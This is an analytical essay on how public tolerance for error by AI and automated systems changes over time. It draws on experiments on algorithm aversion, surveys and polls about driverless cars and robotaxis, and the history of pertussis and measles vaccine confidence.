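In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) doubt that the effect is a universal feature of the mind. Their main evidence from people concerns judgements of body size. In two studies by Devine and colleagues, young women's judgements shifted when thin bodies became more or less common, but young men's did not. Albrecht and Spektor take this as a sign that stereotypes learned from the media determine where the effect appears. However, the young men's judgements did shift when the researchers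 changed how common muscular bodies were. This weakens the evidence and suggests that people adjust along whichever dimension they care about.

Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network with a short memory to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. Tested on 838 common items and 161 rare ones, it identified nearly all the common items but only 61% of the rare ones. People in Levari's experiments made the opposite error. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that learning from a sequence of examples is not enough to produce the human effect.

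But the network had learned from correct labels, which are a form of feedback. It then behaved like the people who sorted shapes after a round of corrections and stayed cautious when the corrections stopped, so the simulation is a poor model of people who were never given correct answers. Albrecht and Spektor accept that other networks might behave differently. Their result may be more useful as a warning about automated reviewers, because a program trained to make as few mistakes as possible on records with few errors will tend to report that there are none.

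They also write that nobody has systematically tested what happens when a socially undesirable category becomes rare. Threatening faces and unethical proposals seem to be such categories, and AI errors are another.

Later work by Levari, which Albrecht and Spektor describe, points to a more useful limit. According to range-frequency theory, people judge an item partly by where it falls between the most extreme examples they have seen and partly by how it ranks among recent ones. When Levari made blue dots rare but also added more extreme ones, the effect shrank or disappeared. If this holds for AI, an occasional disaster might stop people from counting trivial lapses as serious errors by reminding them what a serious error is. A long run without disasters would have the opposite effect. A disaster could still reduce how many errors people tolerate, because this prediction concerns only how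 they classify them.

### Seeing a machine make a mistake

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper of that name. It means reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as or better than a person. In their five experiments, people and a statistical model made the same forecasts, such as how well students would do on a business degree given their application files. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Those who had seen the model make errors were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

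The result helps explain why people might abandon a machine that protects them, but it doesn't involve standards tightening over the years, because the aversion set in as soon as people saw the model err. In a second paper, from 2018, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A pharmacist who can override the checker might therefore forgive its errors more readily than a patient who cannot.

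Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Their participants had mostly not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which resolves much of the conflict with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

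In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) asked people whether a human or an algorithm should decide how to redistribute earnings between two participants. Over 60% chose the algorithm, and worry about biased humans did not explain the choice. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* adds that the experiment had more than 200 participants from the UK and Germany, and that they were less satisfied with the algorithm's decisions than with a human's and thought them less fair. People can evidently want a machine to decide and still judge its decisions more harshly. A patient could likewise support buying the checker and later judge it harshly.

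Human mistakes can also provoke the stronger reaction. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong varied whether a person or an AI made an error and whether the error was minor or serious. Their 250 participants felt more negative about the human for both minor and serious errors. They would not necessarily tolerate more errors from AI, though. Someone might stop using a faulty program without feeling much about it, yet keep going to a pharmacy where a careless pharmacist had made them furious.

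*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* used a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands to test whether citizens hold a public body less responsible when an algorithm discriminates than when an employee does. It found no such leniency. A government that runs a prescription checker should therefore expect as much blame for the checker's errors as for its staff's, and perhaps more political pressure, because the checker's errors all follow from one decision to install it.

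These studies measured reliance, choice, emotion and blame, and a person can be strict on one measure and lenient on another. The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues come closest to tolerance for error as defined here, because participants had to keep or reject a system after seeing it fail. However, participants who rejected the system gave up only a bonus payment, and they did not have to consider anyone the model might have protected.

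### One AI's error and the reputation of others

Low tolerance for AI error does some good if people reject a faulty system in favour of a better one, but they cannot do so if the first system's errors also make them distrust the better one. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used four experiments in different settings to compare reactions to an error by an AI system with reactions to a similar error by a person. People lowered their opinion of other AI systems after an AI's error more than they lowered their opinion of other people after a human's error. This seems to be because they see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its errors.

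In the pharmacy case, people who distrust all checkers because of the old one's errors may refuse the safer rival, the only replacement that would make a strict limit worthwhile, and go back to the pharmacists.

Some generalisation is reasonable, because copies of one program share its faults. An error in one hospital is good evidence about the same program in another. Two programs from different companies may also share faults if both rely on the same underlying model. A chatbot's mistake, however, is little evidence about a system that reads X-rays. The belief that AI cannot learn is also partly right, since many systems don't change between updates. Dai and colleagues' comparison with human error doesn't show how much of the extra distrust is justified, because people are less alike than copies of a program.

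A company might try to limit the damage with an apology. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of chatbot apology: routine, empathic and explanatory. The 162 participants generally preferred the explanatory apology, but sometimes favoured the empathic one when the error involved bias. In the earlier *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people dealt online with AI agents that made mistakes. They found the agents more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors when the agents accepted blame and apologised sincerely than when the agents blamed others.

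Neither experiment shows that an apology makes people accept a higher error rate. People can prefer one apology to another and still distrust the chatbot whatever it writes. A good apology also shouldn't raise tolerance by itself, because a useful explanation helps people judge whether the error is likely to recur, which can justify either more or less trust. Researchers quoted by the University at Buffalo (2025) advise firms not to exaggerate what AI can do, and to teach employees in advance why it sometimes errs so that trust does not collapse after a mistake.

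### Asking about people first

Participants in the experiments on single errors learn little or nothing about how often humans fail at the same task. Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter, Ben Lyons, Adrienn Ujhelyi and Monika Kovacs tested what happens when people have human failings in mind. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, they surveyed more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. The polling company YouGov recruited the respondents from online panels, with samples meant to approximate each country's population. The researchers registered their plans in advance.

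Every participant was asked how likely they thought they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, once if human recruiters ran the selection and once if AI did. The researchers randomized the order of the two questions. People asked about human recruiters first were less worried about discrimination by AI than people asked about AI first. People asked about AI first were more worried about discrimination by humans than people asked about humans first.

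The finding about AI supports part of the forgetting claim. If thinking about human bias makes AI look better, AI should look worse once people stop thinking about it. The finding about recruiters points the other way, since it suggests that people who are used to a machine judge human work more severely. Like loss aversion, that would give patients in the pharmacy's twentieth year a reason to keep the checker, if someone told them how often pharmacists used to make mistakes.

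The announcement gives no effect sizes, and a sample this large can detect very small effects. With about 5,500 people in each group and a yes-or-no question that split opinion evenly, a difference of two percentage points would be statistically significant. The result shows that order matters, but the effect of reminding people of human error could be too small to change a vote or a regulator's decision.

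Both shifts may also arise because people keep their second answer close to their first. Suppose that, before making any comparison, people rate the risk of discrimination at 6 out of 10 for AI and 4 for humans, and that their second answer drifts one point towards their first. People asked about AI first would then give humans a 5, and people asked about humans first would give AI a 5. Worry about humans would have risen and worry about AI would have fallen, as in the survey, without anyone thinking harder about either. This explanation works only if people start out more worried about AI, so the eight countries might offer a way to check it. In any country where people start out more worried about human recruiters, drift would make AI look worse after the question about humans, whereas a real comparison with human failings should still make it look better.

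The order of questions can affect measurements of a double standard. The Copenhagen hospital staff, who would accept fewer errors from AI than from colleagues, were always asked about colleagues first. If their answers followed the pattern in Stoeckel's survey, being asked about AI first would have made them stricter towards both. Surveys of how safe self-driving cars should be have the same problem when only one version mentions human drivers.

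Stoeckel himself warns in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* that AI can seem more acceptable by comparison even if nobody has shown that the particular system is fair. People who want to promote AI could therefore talk about human bias instead of testing their own product. This is a good reason to give the public measured error rates for both humans and AI, since a general reminder that humans err would improve the image of good and bad systems alike.

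### From one sitting to twenty years

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, whereas the change in the pharmacy takes twenty years. The difference matters most for the experiments on dots and faces, where participants judged hundreds of examples in quick succession, so the recent mix was fresh in their minds. A newspaper reader may hear of only one serious AI error in a month. Albrecht and Spektor also note that researchers don't know whether people's definitions change permanently or only while they are seeing the unusual mix.

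Organisations can guard against shifting definitions by writing them down. A hospital that defines a serious error as one that leads to an extra night's stay can apply the same rule for decades, whereas Levari's participants had only an instruction to be consistent. The rule keeps the hospital's statistics consistent unless a committee rewrites it, but it doesn't stop patients from widening their own definitions.

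Over twenty years the population changes too. No one in the experiments had grown up with the machine and never known the human alternative. Researchers can imitate this change in the laboratory by replacing participants. In a 1961 study, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell had groups estimate how far a point of light moved in a dark room. The light was still, but members planted by the researchers gave wildly exaggerated estimates. The researchers then replaced the members one at a time. After the last planted member had left, the exaggeration lasted for four or five generations of newcomers, gradually fading.

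A similar design could test forgetting. A group would begin with human checkers who make many mistakes, then switch to a machine that makes fewer, and decide in every round whether to keep it. Newcomers would gradually replace the members who had seen the human checkers, and half the groups would receive the figures for the earlier errors. To separate forgetting from boredom, some groups would keep all their original members throughout. If forgetting matters, groups of newcomers should reject the machine more often than groups of veterans, and seeing the figures should greatly reduce that difference.

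## Surveys of how safe people want machines to be

Psychologists and pollsters have also asked people directly how safe a machine must be before they would use it. The most detailed answers are about driverless cars, which now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

### Naming a limit for driverless cars

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 people. In the first, 1,745 Americans moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how much safer than the average human driver a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver working for Uber or Lyft. On this scale, a car that was 50% safer would have half as many accidents as the average driver, and one that was 100% safer would have none.

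Only 11% of respondents would have ridden in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, and people were no more willing to ride with a human driver who was 10% safer. But when the car or driver avoided 75% or 90% of accidents, significantly fewer people accepted the car than the driver.

The same people estimated how many accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and people who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car. Similarly, 73% of drivers in an American Automobile Association (AAA) survey considered themselves better than average (Fortune, 2018).

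Such answers are more reasonable than they look, because a few bad drivers can cause most of the crashes. Suppose five drivers have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 crashes over their lifetimes. The average is 6, and four of the five have fewer. If all five drove like the middle driver, who has 3 crashes, the total would fall by half.

The second study avoided this problem by using ranks. Its 896 participants said what share of American drivers they were safer than, and what share a self-driving car or a taxi driver would have to be safer than. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, though only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver. Participants again demanded more safety from the car than from the taxi driver.

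In the third study, 1,925 online workers required, on average, that the car be safer than 79% of drivers and the human driver safer than 68%. The standard for the car is demanding, because a car safer than 80% of the drivers in the invented group of five must have fewer than 2 crashes where the average driver has 6, a reduction of more than two thirds.

Half of these workers first read that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. On average, they placed their own driving at the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the other workers, and they were willing to accept less safe human drivers. The minimum safety they required of self-driving cars was not significantly different. If people set that minimum by comparing the car with themselves, it should have been lower too. The link between self-image and strictness in the first two studies may therefore have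 another cause, such as some people moving every slider further to the right.

The third study took place in May 2018, two months after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, and that death may have made respondents stricter about cars. But the gap also appeared in the other studies, and it resembles the one at the Copenhagen hospital, where staff would accept about 40% fewer errors from AI than from colleagues.

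People may accept less safe machines in practice than they say they would. The market research company JD Power asked 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco about robotaxis, and nearly 60% of those who had ridden in one did not think it drove better than a human. The answers in Shariff's first study suggest that hardly anyone would accept a car that is no better than average, but early riders are an adventurous group. In the second study, 19 of the 449 people who answered about cars would have ridden in one that ranked among the country's worst drivers, and only one person would have accepted such a human driver.

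The safety levels people ask for in surveys matter most if regulators adopt them. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 report on self-driving cars by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It estimated that allowing the cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

### Limits for AI in general

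People set different limits for different tasks. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a September 2024 survey of members of an online panel in four English-speaking countries. Of the 170 who answered both questions, 24% called accuracy extremely important in the AI tools they used for work, and 9% did so for tools in their private lives. The survey did not define "accurate", and it asked how much accuracy mattered to people, not how many errors they would accept. Still, the difference makes sense, since a wrong figure in a contract can do more harm than a bad restaurant recommendation.

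In JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), 54% of American vehicle owners had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, and 31% had high trust in one to transport children.

Surveys that ask about "AI" without naming a task are hard to interpret. If people think of holiday planning when they hear the word in 2024 and of medical diagnosis in 2028, their answers will become stricter even if nobody changes their limit for either task.

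The 94% of Australians who expect AI to match or beat the safety of commercial aviation were answering a question of this kind. They said what they expected, and people can expect airline-level safety while still using a chatbot that gives them a wrong answer every week. Noetel reports other answers from the same survey that come closer to showing how much risk people would accept, because the questions included trade-offs. Eighty percent would support a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and twenty more years of life.

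Those people rejected the risk while aware of the benefits, so their strictness cannot come from forgetting those benefits. But they were thinking about an enormous disaster, the kind of danger people dread most. We can learn little from their answers about how much risk they would accept from a prescription checker that harms one patient at a time.

### Fear of self-driving cars since 2016

Each of these surveys measured opinion only once. AAA, however, has asked American drivers about riding in self-driving cars every year since 2016, according to AAA Oregon/Idaho. The answers below come from AAA's announcements and press reports.

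| AAA survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75% | | |
| Early 2017 | 78% | | |
| December 2017 | 63% | | |
| April 2018 | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| 2019 | 71% | | |
| 2021 | 54% | | |
| 2022 | 55% | | |
| 2023 | 68% | | |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

Fear of self-driving cars was highest at the start, when almost nobody had seen one, and it has since fallen and risen twice. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for the 888 drivers in the latest survey. Two surveys of that size must differ by about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the fall from 66% to 61% may be chance. The jump from 55% to 68% (Teslarati, 2024) is too large to dismiss as chance.

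AAA may also have changed the survey's wording. In April 2018, only 7% of drivers were unsure, but Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports 25% for 2024, and InsideEVs reports 26% for 2025. An increase this large suggests that AAA changed the question or the answer choices. A change between 2019 and 2021 would help explain why fear dropped by 17 points in that period without an obvious cause.

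Whether tolerance appears to have grown therefore depends on which column is used. Between April 2018 and January 2025, the share of drivers who were afraid fell from 73% to 61%, which suggests growing tolerance, but the share who would trust the car also fell, from 20% to 13%.

AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports on a separate survey of about 2,000 people a year, which kept its questions and definitions the same. Respondents first watched a video explaining the levels of automation. Over the period, drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis, buses and private cars, and trusted the most automated cars less to prevent crashes. Their comfort with fully automated trains rose, as did their trust in systems that steer and control speed while the driver keeps watch.

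Most newer American cars have the features that make up such a system, so drivers grew more trusting of the automation they could use themselves and less trusting of the kind most had never tried. The rise in trust fits the idea that familiarity loosens people's standards. The Foundation's researchers suspect that trust in the second kind fell because of news reports of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and through police scenes.

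A group of 316 drivers answered in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. The second time, about 35% preferred less automation than before and 23% preferred more. The group was not representative, and drivers who had first chosen full automation could change only toward less. But if the shift is real, new generations did not cause it, because these drivers were already teenagers or adults when first surveyed.

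Other national polls show little movement. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 13% of Americans considered fully driverless vehicles the safest option on the roads, down from 18% in 2018 (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). JD Power's index of confidence in self-driving vehicles was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026.

National opinion of driverless cars stayed flat or became slightly worse over these years. This partly supports the tightening claim but not the forgetting claim, since human drivers still cause crashes every day.

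### What crashes and breakdowns do to opinion

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. AAA found that the share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars rose from 63% in December 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reports that fear among millennials rose from 49% to 64%. A year later, 71% of all drivers were still afraid, according to *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*.

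This is the clearest case of a crash changing national opinion, because the two surveys were only four months apart. But the share of people who were afraid after the crash was still lower than the 78% that Fortune (2017) reported a year before it. The crash may have reversed a recent decline in fear more than it created a new fear.

Shariff and colleagues point out that the death drew far more attention than any of the roughly 37,000 others on American roads that year. Some loss of confidence was still reasonable, because a death caused by a small test fleet that has driven few miles is real evidence that the fleet is dangerous.

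The rise in fear also does not necessarily mean that people became less tolerant of crashes. Suppose a woman is willing to ride in self-driving cars if they crash no more than 5 times per million miles. Before the news from Tempe, she believes they crash 4 times, and afterwards she believes it is 8. She now tells AAA that she is afraid, but her limit is still 5. To detect a change in tolerance, a pollster would have to ask both how many crashes people would accept and how many they think there are.

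The next well-known incident had no visible effect on the national figures. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after a human driver knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. AAA usually runs its survey early in the year, so the jump to 68% came before the incident, and the next figure was two points lower.

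On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 of Waymo's robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and at least 63 times someone had to retrieve one by hand, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. City supervisors held a hearing about it in March.

San Francisco voters were fairly forgiving in a 2026 poll. The San Francisco Chronicle surveyed 1,077 of them, and 42% thought self-driving cars were a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit, which reprinted the story. Among those who took a side, 70% were in favour. A July 2025 poll, taken before the power cut, asked the city's voters whether to allow the cars, and again 70% of those who took a side were in favour. The questions differ, and the large share of people with mixed feelings may hide a change, but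 a collapse in support would have shown up.

Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, and that federal regulators opened an investigation. The child had emerged suddenly from behind a parked SUV at school drop-off time.

Between February and May, researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County. According to USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026), only 9% rated driverless vehicles as safe from accidents. Cars with human drivers also got low ratings. Only 12% rated Uber and Lyft as safe, which was not significantly different from the figure for driverless vehicles, and 27% rated private cars as safe.

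### Cities where robotaxis already run

The best evidence about the effect of exposure comes from San Francisco, because pollsters asked its voters the same question twice. In September 2023, 44% supported allowing driverless vehicles to carry passengers in the city and 51% opposed it. By July 2025, 67% supported it and 29% opposed it, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). GrowSF is a political advocacy group and titled its article about the poll *Everybody loves Waymo*, but the question was neutral, and the 23-point rise in support is far larger than the poll's margin of error.

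One explanation is that voters got used to the cars by seeing them every day. Another is that they learned something about safety. Among supporters, 30% said their reason was that the cars were safer than human driving, and 16% said it was that they were safer than ride-shares. These supporters were using human drivers as their baseline, which is easy to do in a city where both kinds of driver share the streets.

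A third explanation is that the cars had changed. GrowSF blames incidents involving Cruise for part of the earlier scepticism. The 2023 poll took place a month before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, so it could only have reflected earlier incidents. By 2025 Cruise was gone, and voters were judging a fleet run mainly by Waymo. If they approved because the worse operator had left, their tolerance for error may not have grown.

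Comparisons between cities show the same pattern. In the survey that Kothari describes, 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought that robotaxis should be legal, against 34% elsewhere. Parents in those areas were also more willing to let their children ride in one, though only 30% were, against 12% elsewhere. In June 2026, 36% of people in Austin, where Waymo had operated for longer, considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, according to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026). In Denver, where Waymo was preparing to start, Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 58% of likely voters had never ridden in a robotaxi and thought they were unlikely to.

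These differences would exist to some extent even if exposure had no effect. Waymo may begin in cities where it expects people to welcome it, and Austin has many technology workers.

Comparing riders with other people has a worse flaw, because people who are already comfortable with driverless cars may be more likely to ride in them. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults, 5% of whom had ridden in a driverless car. Of those riders, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, against 5% of everyone else (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Pew could have got these figures even if no ride had ever changed anyone's mind. Suppose 7 of every 100 Americans have always been comfortable with the idea. If 2 of those 7 take a ride, and 3 of the other 93 do so because a friend has booked one, then 40% of riders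 and about 5% of non-riders will be comfortable.

JD Power found in 2024 that among people who had never taken a robotaxi, those living in cities with robotaxis were more confident about them. Willingness to try the cars cannot explain this, since none of these people had chosen to ride, but differences between cities might. Together with the change in San Francisco, the finding makes it more likely than not that living alongside robotaxis raises acceptance. People in other places mostly hear about the cars when something goes wrong.

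By the autumn of 2026 there were signs of a wider shift. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reports on an October poll. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) shows that over the year more Americans said they would consider using Waymo, but their overall impression of the company worsened.

The two results can both be true. An impression score is the percentage of people who like a brand minus the percentage who dislike it. Suppose 10 people in 100 like Waymo, 5 dislike it and the rest have no opinion, for a score of 5. If Waymo then expands and more people hear of it, 20 might like it and 18 dislike it. The score would fall to 2, although twice as many people might book a ride.

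### Fear, liking and willingness to ride

AAA measures fear of self-driving cars, YouGov measures liking for a brand, and most city polls measure either willingness to ride or support for the cars. None of them measures tolerance for error. GrowSF asked whether the city should allow the cars but didn't mention an error rate. Shariff and colleagues asked for an error rate, but only the rate at which each person would ride. A person may refuse to ride without wanting the cars banned, just as someone afraid of flying may not want airlines grounded.

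People also refuse machines for reasons unrelated to error. In a survey of 2,081 Americans by the polling project Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, 26% said they would not consider a robotaxi in any circumstances, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. Trust remained limited even when the survey asked people to assume that the cars were completely safe. No improvement in safety would persuade the 26%, so their refusal doesn't show how many crashes they would tolerate.

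Some opponents of driverless cars may be worried about jobs. About 85% of Americans believe that widespread use of the cars would put people out of work, according to The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026). In San Francisco, much of the lobbying for tighter limits on Waymo comes from unions that represent human drivers. If jobs became scarcer, opposition could grow even as the cars became safer and people's tolerance for crashes stayed the same. In a poll that measured only support, this would look like falling tolerance.

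A belief that driverless cars are dangerous can produce the same result. In May 2026, YouGov had 1,112 Americans choose between a car driven by an average person and a driverless car, apparently as the safer of the two. In *Driverless Cars* (2026), 61% chose the human driver and 11% the driverless car. Someone who refuses to ride because they believe driverless cars crash more often may be applying the same safety limit to human drivers and driverless cars.

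People may use a service even if they don't rate it as safe. In the Los Angeles survey, 28% of residents had used a service such as Uber or Lyft in the past year, but only 12% rated those services as safe from accidents. At least one resident in seven had therefore taken rides with human drivers without rating the service safe.

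## Vaccines after the diseases became rare

Vaccines are a better case than driverless cars for studying whether people forget the dangers a technology reduced. Few parents in rich countries have seen a child with diphtheria or polio, and health departments have counted cases and vaccinations for decades. Polls about driverless cars go back only about ten years, and anyone can still see how human drivers perform.

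### Five stages of a vaccination programme

In 1994 Robert Chen of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and his colleagues outlined how a vaccination programme tends to develop. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses this outline in its vaccine safety training, and *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Anaphylaxis* describes its stages. Before a vaccine exists, many people catch the disease and nobody has side effects. Once a vaccine arrives, cases fall and real or supposed side effects appear. Worry about safety tends to grow when coverage is highest. News reports about a few cases of side effects then damage confidence, coverage drops and the disease returns. The outbreak, or a new vaccine, restores confidence. If vaccination finally eradicates the disease, everyone can stop vaccinating and the side effects end.

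As a disease becomes rare, the vaccine's side effects become more prominent even if the vaccine never changes. In an invented example, a disease harms 1,000 of the million children born in a country each year before vaccination, and the vaccine harms 1 in 100,000 of those who get it. With 95% of children vaccinated, the vaccine harms about 10 a year. If the disease now harms only 2, the vaccine causes five times as many injuries as the disease. Without the programme, the disease would harm 1,000 children a year, but a parent who compares 10 with 2 might think the programme should stop.

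Palacios (2018), in *Forgotten, but not forgiven*, objects that the model depends on outbreaks to correct people's mistakes, and outbreaks can come too late. Measles returns quickly, but the human papillomavirus spreads mostly without symptoms and causes cancer years later, so a country that stopped vaccinating against it would have no early warning.

The sketch also doesn't specify how rare a disease must become or how long any stage lasts, so almost any fall and rise in vaccination coverage will fit it. A harder test is whether coverage falls because the disease is rare and recovers because the disease returns.

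### Whooping cough in England

England and Wales began routine vaccination against whooping cough, or pertussis, in 1957. By 1972 doctors were reporting just over 2,000 cases a year, a record low. In 1974 a medical report blamed the vaccine for neurological illness in 36 children, and newspapers and television covered the story. *Pertussis immunisation and control in England and Wales, 1957 to 2012* (Amirthalingam, Gupta and Campbell, 2013) reports that uptake in England fell from 79% in 1973 to 31% in 1978. An epidemic between 1977 and 1979 put about 5,000 people in hospital and killed 38, and two more epidemics followed.

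Palacios gives the figures that people usually quote for this episode, in which vaccination coverage fell from 81% to 31% and then recovered to 93%. These figures don't show how slow the recovery was. Coverage collapsed over about five years. It began to rise in 1980, but didn't pass 75% until 1988 and reached 92% in 1992.

The first rise in coverage fits Chen's model because it came straight after the first epidemic. But other events during the recovery could also have raised coverage. A 1982 study showed that the vaccine prevented serious disease, the government ran a publicity campaign in 1985, and family doctors began to receive payments for meeting coverage targets. In 1988 the High Court ruled that a link between the vaccine and permanent brain damage had not been proved. Nobody can tell how far coverage would have recovered through fear of the disease alone.

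Forgetting is also a doubtful explanation for the collapse. A mother aged 25 in 1974 was born in 1949. At the rates Amirthalingam and colleagues give for 1950 to 1953, about one child in five would have had a reported case of whooping cough by the age of ten, and many other cases went unreported. Parents of that generation still remembered the disease, and many had survived it, which may have made it seem less frightening.

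Some critics of the vaccine argued that whooping cough had become less dangerous without it, and they were partly right. Of every 1,000 infants with a reported case, about 66 died in 1944–45 and 9 in 1954–57, before routine vaccination began. After that, the death rate among infants who caught the disease hardly changed, but infant deaths still fell by nearly 90% by the early 1970s because far fewer infants caught it. The vaccines used before 1968 were also only 20–30% effective, so doubts about them had some basis.

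The evidence that the vaccine caused brain damage was weaker. Gavi's *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare* notes that 12 of the children had shown signs of vulnerability, such as convulsions, before vaccination. Some of the other cases could have been coincidence. Suppose that 600,000 babies a year each get three doses in their first year, and that 300 of them develop a seizure disorder at random times during that year. Since three of the year's 52 weeks directly follow a dose, about 17 babies would become ill in the week after a vaccination even if the vaccine were harmless.

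A large British study in 1981 estimated the risk of lasting damage at about 1 in 310,000, with a margin of error from 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 5.3 million. Researchers later showed that a rare genetic disorder, Dravet syndrome, could explain such cases.

### The same vaccine in other countries

Opposition also disrupted pertussis vaccination outside Britain. *Impact of Anti-Vaccine Movements on Pertussis Control* (Gangarosa, Galazka and colleagues, 1998) compares countries where this happened with countries that kept up vaccination. The table shows its figures for three of the countries with disrupted vaccination, beside Amirthalingam and colleagues' figures for England.

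| Country | Coverage before | Lowest coverage | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 79% (1973) | 31% (1978) | 92% by 1992 |
| Ireland | Over 60% (early 1970s) | 30% (after 1976) | 65% in 1990 |
| Japan | Nearly 80% (1974) | 10% (1976) | New vaccine from 1981; cases fell sharply |
| Sweden | 90% (1974) | 12% (1979) | Gave up the vaccine and waited for a safer one |

Japan's experience fits the model closely. In 1974 it had few cases of whooping cough and no deaths, and activists argued that the country no longer needed the vaccine. After two infants died within a day of vaccination, the government stopped using it for a time. In a 1979 epidemic, more than 13,000 people fell ill and 41 died. Japan then adopted an acellular vaccine, which contains purified parts of the bacterium instead of whole cells and has fewer side effects.

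Sweden is a poor example of confidence in a vaccine falling after the disease became rare. Its paediatricians lost confidence in the whooping cough vaccine while the disease was becoming more common, partly because some vaccinated children caught it. Whooping cough came back, with more than 10,000 cases a year, but the authorities did not return to the old vaccine.

Rarity alone didn't cause vaccination to collapse either. Hungary kept its reported rate below one case per 100,000 people for almost thirty years with nearly complete coverage, and Poland and East Germany did almost as well. All three had communist governments for most of that time, so organised opposition was hardly possible. The United States did have a protest movement after the 1982 television programme "Vaccine Roulette", but schools required the vaccine, and 90–95% of children starting school had still had it.

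People can get used to a disease, as they get used to road deaths. In West Germany, whooping cough was plainly visible, but vaccine coverage was only 11%. More than a third of children had had whooping cough by the time they started school, and many doctors considered it a normal childhood illness. In Italy, 87% of mothers thought the disease was dangerous, but fewer than 40% of young children were vaccinated, because many paediatricians did not recommend the vaccine.

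Gangarosa and colleagues grouped countries by whether opposition had disrupted vaccination. Their comparison is therefore strong evidence that disrupting vaccination brings the disease back, even allowing for differences in how countries count cases, but much weaker evidence about why the opposition arose.

### What parents do when the disease returns

In 2015 measles spread from Disneyland in California and infected 147 people. In *The Vaccine Conundrum*, from Columbia Mailman School of Public Health, the paediatrician Paul Offit recalled that even doctors known for doubting vaccines were giving more measles shots than ever because parents were frightened. Economists have measured this reaction by comparing places and years with more and less disease.

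*Private Vaccination and Public Health* (Philipson, 1996) used a national health survey to study when American children got their first measles vaccination between 1984 and 1990. The more measles there was in a child's state, the younger the child was at vaccination. According to a later review, *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* (Philipson, 1999), the statistical model estimated an unvaccinated child's chance of getting the vaccine each month. Measles cases affected that chance more than any other factor, including several public health policies.

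A child vaccinated at 13 months instead of 18 counts as an effect in this study, so it is better evidence about delay than about refusal. Philipson also could not establish whether parents were reacting to news reports or to health departments' efforts.

*Does Disease Cause Vaccination?* (Oster, 2016) used kindergarten-entry vaccination records from twelve states to compare each county with itself over time. After a year with a very large whooping cough outbreak, averaging about 150 cases, the share of vaccinated children rose by 1.2 percentage points, or 28% of the children who would otherwise have been unvaccinated. An outbreak averaging 5 cases raised the share by about 0.4 points, so thirty times as many cases had only three times the effect.

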